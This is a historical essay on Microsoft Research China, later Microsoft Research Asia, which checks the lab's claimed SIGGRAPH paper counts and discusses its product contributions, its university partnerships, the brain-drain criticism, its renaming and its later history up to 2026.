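When the SIGGRAPH result came through, Ya-Qin Zhang joked that the number of papers should now grow exponentially, to two the next year and eight by 2003. Wang writes that the lab had seven in 2003, tied with MIT for the most in the world.

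The conference record doesn't support that figure. dblp's *ACM Transactions on Graphics (TOG), Volume 22* lists only three SIGGRAPH 2003 papers by Shum, Guo or Tong, and Shum is an author of all three. The database gives no affiliations, so this check could have missed a paper by other Beijing researchers, but four more are unlikely. Microsoft's *Rashid*, an account of a talk by Rick Rashid that apparently dates from 2003, gives the whole company's total as 11 of the 80 papers. At least six of the listed papers are by well-known researchers at the Redmond and Cambridge labs, such as Hugues Hoppe and Andrew Blake, with no apparent co-author in Beijing, so at most five of the 11 could be from Beijing.

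The figure of seven may be misremembered. Microsoft's labs together had seven SIGGRAPH papers in 2002, and the Beijing lab had seven papers at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, in 2004. Or Wang's sources may have counted short presentations as well as full papers.

Buderi and Huang report that, by Shum's count, Beijing had five of the 80 SIGGRAPH papers in 2004. They add that no other lab or department came close, which can't be right either. *Microsoft Research to Present Graphics Breakthroughs at SIGGRAPH* (2004) gives 12 papers for the company's Beijing, Cambridge and Redmond labs together, so the other two must have produced at least seven without Beijing. Shum remembers nine from Beijing in 2005. Growth from one paper in 2000 to probably three in 2003, five in 2004 and nine in 2005 would still be remarkable for a lab founded in 1998.

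It is harder to tell how much of this came from the training. Lee had picked his local recruits from the best PhDs in China, and some of the returnees already knew how to get a paper accepted. Shum had published at SIGGRAPH before his Beijing group existed. The lab had money for equipment and put much of its effort into a few conferences, where success was easy to count. Any of these advantages would have raised publication numbers even without the weekly reports.

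The early papers don't show whether the lab's publishing success came from its leaders' experience or from the training of its recruits, because experienced researchers were co-authors. Lee co-wrote the pinyin paper, and Shum co-wrote "Plenoptic Sampling" and all three of the papers identified for 2003. Papers by the local recruits alone would be better evidence that they had learned to publish on their own. The first successes came within two years of the lab's opening, which suggests that the leaders' experience mattered most at the start. Training could explain more of the later growth, when there were many more young researchers for each experienced one.

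### From papers to products

The lab was expected to supply technology to Microsoft as well as publish, and the company counted the technologies that went into its products. It reported 72 in November 2003, or more than one a month since the lab opened. Shum put the number at close to 100 a year later and told Taft in January 2006 that it was about 120. These are Microsoft's own totals, and the company didn't explain what it counted as one technology, so a language model and a small improvement to a video program might each have counted once.

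One of the 72, AutoMovie, came from HongJiang Zhang's group. This feature of the Movie Maker 2 program in Windows XP turned long home videos into short films set to music. The group studied amateur footage to find out what distinguished the good parts. For instance, when people pan across a scene and then hold the camera still, they have usually found something interesting. The software picked out such shots, detected the beat of a song and cut the film to match its tempo and length. Microsoft's product manager tried it on 40 minutes of a friend's holiday video and got five good minutes, mostly of the friend's child.

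Jian Wang, who had joined the lab to help people type Chinese, led a team that worked on pen input for the Tablet PC. The team's software classified each stroke as writing or drawing and sent only the writing to be recognized as text. Lee had predicted in 1998 that pens would make it easier to enter Chinese, but Microsoft sold the Tablet PC's pen input to users of any language.

The lab employed a team of developers to help researchers find uses for their work. The developers asked the product groups in Redmond what they needed, looked for suitable work in Beijing and helped turn it into a prototype. Other Microsoft Research labs later set up similar teams.

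## From Microsoft Research China to Microsoft Research Asia

The lab supplied technology to Microsoft and also funded other people's research. Microsoft reported in 2003 that 20 percent of the lab's annual budget went to projects meant to advance computer science broadly, including in fields outside the company's interests. The lab had courted Chinese institutions from its first day, when it had only five or six employees. According to Wang, more than 300 guests came to the opening ceremony, including 18 members of the national academies, four university presidents and 29 government officials.

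### Ties with Chinese institutions

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a major funder of the country's basic research, was one of the lab's first partners. The two signed an agreement in June 1999, and by 2002 they were jointly paying for long-term work in applied mathematics, computer science and electrical engineering.

The lab also held a conference, "Computing in the 21st Century", to bring well-known computer scientists to Chinese audiences. It began in 1999 and became an annual event with Chinese co-sponsors, including the NSFC. In an interview that Microsoft published on 17 October 2001, the day the third conference opened, Ya-Qin Zhang said that nearly 10,000 researchers, professors and students had attended since 1999. Past speakers included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing: Butler Lampson, Jim Gray and Raj Reddy. Two more winners,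 Tony Hoare and John Hopcroft, were due to speak that week, along with Gates. Lampson, Gray and Hoare all worked for Microsoft, so students also saw what kind of scientist the company employed.

By November 2004 the conference was being held in more than one city. Buderi and Huang describe an audience of 3,400 at Tsinghua, with the speakers' faces on seven-foot placards outside, and a repeat of the event in Chengdu, where there were rumours of a black market in tickets. At the Beijing press conference, Chinese journalists put almost all their questions to the physicist Chen Ning Yang, even after a Microsoft representative reminded them that it was Microsoft's event.

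In 2000 the lab also set up joint laboratories for multimedia at Tsinghua, visual perception at Zhejiang University and machine translation at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) became the fourth partner that September. HKUST called its joint lab "virtual", which suggests an agreement to work together rather than a new building. Some of the joint work had already begun, and Harry Shum had held a part-time teaching post at HKUST since 1999.

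Buderi and Huang write that in November 2004 the lab signed a "historic agreement" with China's Ministry of Education to create joint labs at four universities. These universities had already hosted joint labs for four years, so the ministry was probably giving the existing labs official status.

The lab offered students internships and fellowships. A fellowship came with a monthly stipend, a summer internship and a yearly trip to an international conference. Fourteen students received one in 2001, and by October 2002 there had been 59 recipients, according to Microsoft. The company reported more than 200 interns by then, while Shum gave a figure of 1,500 two years later. The earlier figure covered only doctoral students, but part of the increase could be real, since the lab had about 200 interns at a time in 2004, or 300 including its engineering offshoot.

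Microsoft's largest promise to the universities was the Great Wall Plan of June 2002, under which it agreed to provide 200 million yuan (about $24 million) over three years, or about $8 million a year, in investment, sponsorship and donations. If the lab was still spending at the rate planned in 1998, a fifth of its budget would have been less than $3 million a year, so most of the money probably came from elsewhere in Microsoft or took the form of software. The company had a separate programme to donate software worth $5 million to 15 universities.

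In return, Microsoft got to know students before they graduated. Interns' professors often supervised their projects jointly with the lab's researchers, about 30 of whom also supervised doctoral students as guest professors. The government allowed the lab to train postdoctoral researchers in a centre run with Tsinghua, a status that Microsoft said no other foreign company had received independently. The NSFC got foreign speakers and extra research money, and its name on the conference made the event look less like corporate advertising.

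Some academics preferred Microsoft's approach to that of other companies. Helen Meng, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Buderi and Huang that most companies wanted finished solutions, "but that's not what we're good at". She was speaking as a guest at a Microsoft event, but her reason is plausible.

### The brain-drain charge

These programmes also helped Microsoft answer the criticism that foreign labs were taking the best graduates away from Chinese institutions. Evidence of this criticism from around 2000 comes mainly from replies to it. Lee had to reassure officials on the point, and in 2001 Ya-Qin Zhang described the lab's principle as "serving China from within Microsoft", which sounds like a response to the same criticism.

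A critic could argue that the lab drew scarce talent away from Chinese science. China had few experienced computer scientists and had paid to train them. The lab hired dozens of new PhDs, along with university teachers who could have trained more. Their inventions would belong to an American company. Ya-Qin Zhang discouraged them from competing for Chinese awards and seeking election to the national academies, so they were partly withdrawing from Chinese science while living in Beijing.

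The founders' attitude may not have helped. Ling Zhijun, a *People's Daily* reporter who spent 16 months interviewing people at the lab, planned to call his book about it "Intelligent Island". Lee liked the title, but some of his colleagues worried that outsiders would take it to mean that nobody else in China was intelligent. Lee later admitted to "a certain degree" of elitism. He said he and his colleagues had thought Chinese research institutions were inadequate in many ways and had hoped to be a model for them.

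Later figures support the critics on where the researchers came from. In *The Roles of Ethnic Chinese Employees in MNCs in China*, Dai (2007) tabulated the lab's staff from its web pages. Of the 65 people he listed with doctorates, 46 had earned them in China, though eight of the 11 senior researchers had American doctorates. Almost all the younger researchers he interviewed stressed the presence of distinguished returnees, who were fewer at universities, as a reason for joining.

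But the numbers were small. The lab had about 100 researchers in 2001. If about 20 had come from abroad, perhaps 80 had come from Chinese institutions, whereas Microsoft had counted 3,500 "top" computer scientists and doctoral students in Beijing alone. How much this mattered depends on whether Lee hired the best ones, as he intended.

The Chinese government seems to have thought the exchange worthwhile. In *Foreign High-Tech R&D in China*, a study for a Washington think tank, Walsh (2003) found that the government offered foreign companies tax rebates, construction loans and other incentives to do research in China. Computer and telecommunications companies had set up more than 200 research centres or programmes there since 1990. Walsh was mainly concerned with the risks to the United States, but one of her conclusions could also support a Chinese critic's case. She judged that the centres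 were contributing at least as much to the foreign companies as to China, especially as more of them were now wholly foreign-owned.

Officials and the lab replied that it was training people China needed. Yaoxue Zhang, the official in charge of higher education, told Microsoft's guests in 2004 that Chinese students needed "the ability to compete internationally" and that he hoped foreign companies would improve their education. Roland Chin, a vice president of HKUST, made the same case but partly conceded the charge. He said Microsoft would help Chinese students by raising standards because "they want to work for multinational companies".

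Ya-Qin Zhang said in 2003 that the lab hired some of its interns and that most of the others easily found jobs at other technology companies. Microsoft (2014) counted more than 4,500 interns and 600 fellowships. Two years later Wang reported more than 4,800 Chinese interns, with over 500 of the lab's alumni working at large Chinese technology companies and over 100 teaching at leading Chinese universities. Even if all of these alumni had been interns, they would be only about one in eight of the Chinese interns. The rest may have gone to smaller companies, moved abroad or stayed at Microsoft. The figures therefore show that the lab made a real contribution to China, but not what usually happened to its interns.

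The disagreement is about what the recruits would have done if the lab hadn't hired them. Xin Tong had an offer from Canada, so the lab may have kept a scientist in China by hiring him. Ming Zhou was already teaching at Tsinghua, so the university lost an experienced teacher when he left. The reply is also more convincing in hindsight than it could have been in 2000, when the universities were already losing people and few alumni had gone back to them.

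### Lee's promotion

In 2000 Microsoft suddenly promoted Lee to vice president and moved him to Redmond. Ya-Qin Zhang, his deputy, became managing director. The change probably came around midyear. Wang dates it to exactly two years after Lee's arrival in China, and Zhang signed the HKUST agreement as head of the lab that September.

At the farewell, the staff sang "Send Off Comrades-in-Arms", a favourite of theirs at karaoke. Lee emailed everyone, saying several times that he did not want to leave and comparing the lab to a home and its staff to a family. It was the only email in Chinese among those from Lee that Ling read for his book.

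Although the lab lost its founder after two years, MIT Technology Review (2004) argued that his promotion had helped it. Robert Buderi, then the magazine's editor, had visited three dozen corporate labs and thought that foreign ones often became second-class citizens in their own companies. By 2004 Microsoft had promoted both Lee and Ya-Qin Zhang from Beijing to headquarters, and Buderi could not remember any other company doing this. He thought the promotions motivated the staff and gave the lab allies close to the product groups. He did not compare the lab's record before and after them, but they would understandably have encouraged ambitious researchers in Beijing.

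The change of director also affected the research. Ya-Qin Zhang started the lab's work on wireless networking, which is why networking had become one of its main research areas by October 2001.

### The new name

Microsoft renamed the lab in 2001, probably near the end of the year. Microsoft's timeline of its Chinese operations gives no month, but the company and Ya-Qin Zhang still called the lab Microsoft Research China in the interview of 17 October 2001. If that name was still current, the change came in the last eleven weeks of the year. Microsoft's preview of Gates's talks that week said only that he would present the achievements of "MSR China", though his visit would have been an obvious occasion to announce a new name.

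No explanation that Microsoft gave for the new name at the time appears to survive. Gates gave the closest thing to an official reason about seven years later, in *Innovating in China*. He wrote that the lab had exceeded his high expectations and that, "as a result", it had expanded to include top researchers from the entire Asia Pacific region and was now known as Microsoft Research Asia.

Dai's staff table makes this hard to accept as a description of the people who worked there. Of the 161 people he listed about five years after the renaming, 147 came from mainland China, three from Taiwan and 11 from elsewhere. He left out some visiting researchers and junior staff, who may have been more varied, but the permanent staff was overwhelmingly Chinese.

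Ya-Qin Zhang had given a different account just before the change, saying in the October 2001 interview that Microsoft had meant the lab to serve "all Asia" with its basic research. If so, the old name had been too narrow from the start. The title of the 1998 press release gives this some support, since it called Beijing the site of Microsoft's "First Asian Research Lab". But most of what the company said in 1998 was about China, and so were the lab's first university programmes. Zhang may have known about the new name and been preparing people for it.

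Dai's chronology describes the renaming as a promotion. It also lists similar promotions for Microsoft's technical support centre in Shanghai, which began in 1998 as a centre for Greater China, became an Asian centre in 1999 and a global one in 2001. Microsoft may therefore have been raising the rank of its successful Chinese operations generally.

In 1998, Microsoft's managers debated whether the lab's Chinese name should mean "research lab" or "research institute", and Lee chose "institute" on the advice of a public relations firm because it was grander. The most likely explanation for the change in 2001 is that "Asia" gave the lab a higher standing within Microsoft and made it a more natural partner for universities outside China, though this is only an inference.

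The lab widened its reach beyond China. It signed an agreement with the University of Sydney in December 2001 that let Australian students spend six months in Beijing, and it began a joint research programme with Tokyo University in March 2002. By October 2002 Microsoft was calling it the company's main research lab in the Asia Pacific region. A third of the 207 professors at its 2004 faculty meeting came from outside China. The "Computing in the 21st Century" conferences reached Seoul in 2007, Singapore in 2008 and Japan in 2009, according to Microsoft's list.

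Little else changed at first. The lab stayed in Beijing under Ya-Qin Zhang, and Rashid remained in charge of Microsoft Research worldwide, so there is no sign of a new reporting line. The lab had about 100 researchers in October 2001 and still had about 100 a year later. It then grew, although Microsoft reported 170 researchers on 3 November 2003 and 150 the next day.

### Later history

The announcement with the higher figure was about a new division, the Advanced Technology Center in Beijing. Microsoft set it up to turn the lab's results into products faster and planned to give it 80 engineers and developers in its first year (Microsoft, 2003).

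Lee left Microsoft in 2005 to run Google's new research centre in China. Microsoft sued to stop him (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft sues to stop Kaifu Lee from joining Google*, 2005). The court heard that Microsoft's failures in the Chinese market had prompted his move, according to a BBC report quoted by China Digital Times.

Others went to Chinese companies. Ya-Qin Zhang became president of the search company Baidu, HongJiang Zhang ran the software company Kingsoft, and Jian Wang led the development of Alibaba's cloud business. At the phone maker Xiaomi's annual meeting in about 2013, HongJiang Zhang asked who in the audience had worked at Microsoft's Advanced Technology Center, and 43 people raised their hands.

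Weise reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had been debating the lab's future for at least a year. They had also considered leaving China altogether in 2023, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window* (AsiaOne, 2026). Microsoft stayed because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies and wanted access to Chinese engineers. As of August 2026, it had no plans to leave.

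Keeping those engineers had become difficult. China Money Network's *Microsoft's Strategic Dilemma in China Amid AI Innovations* (2026) reports that Microsoft moved some of its best engineers to research centres abroad, but many would not go, and senior people left for Chinese universities and companies. In 1998 Lee had struggled to persuade Chinese scientists to leave America.

Microsoft Research Asia has also grown beyond Beijing. By 2021 it was doing research in Shanghai, and in 2025 it opened a lab in Singapore. Microsoft Research's *One year in* (2026) says that the Singapore lab spent its first year building ties with government, universities and industry.
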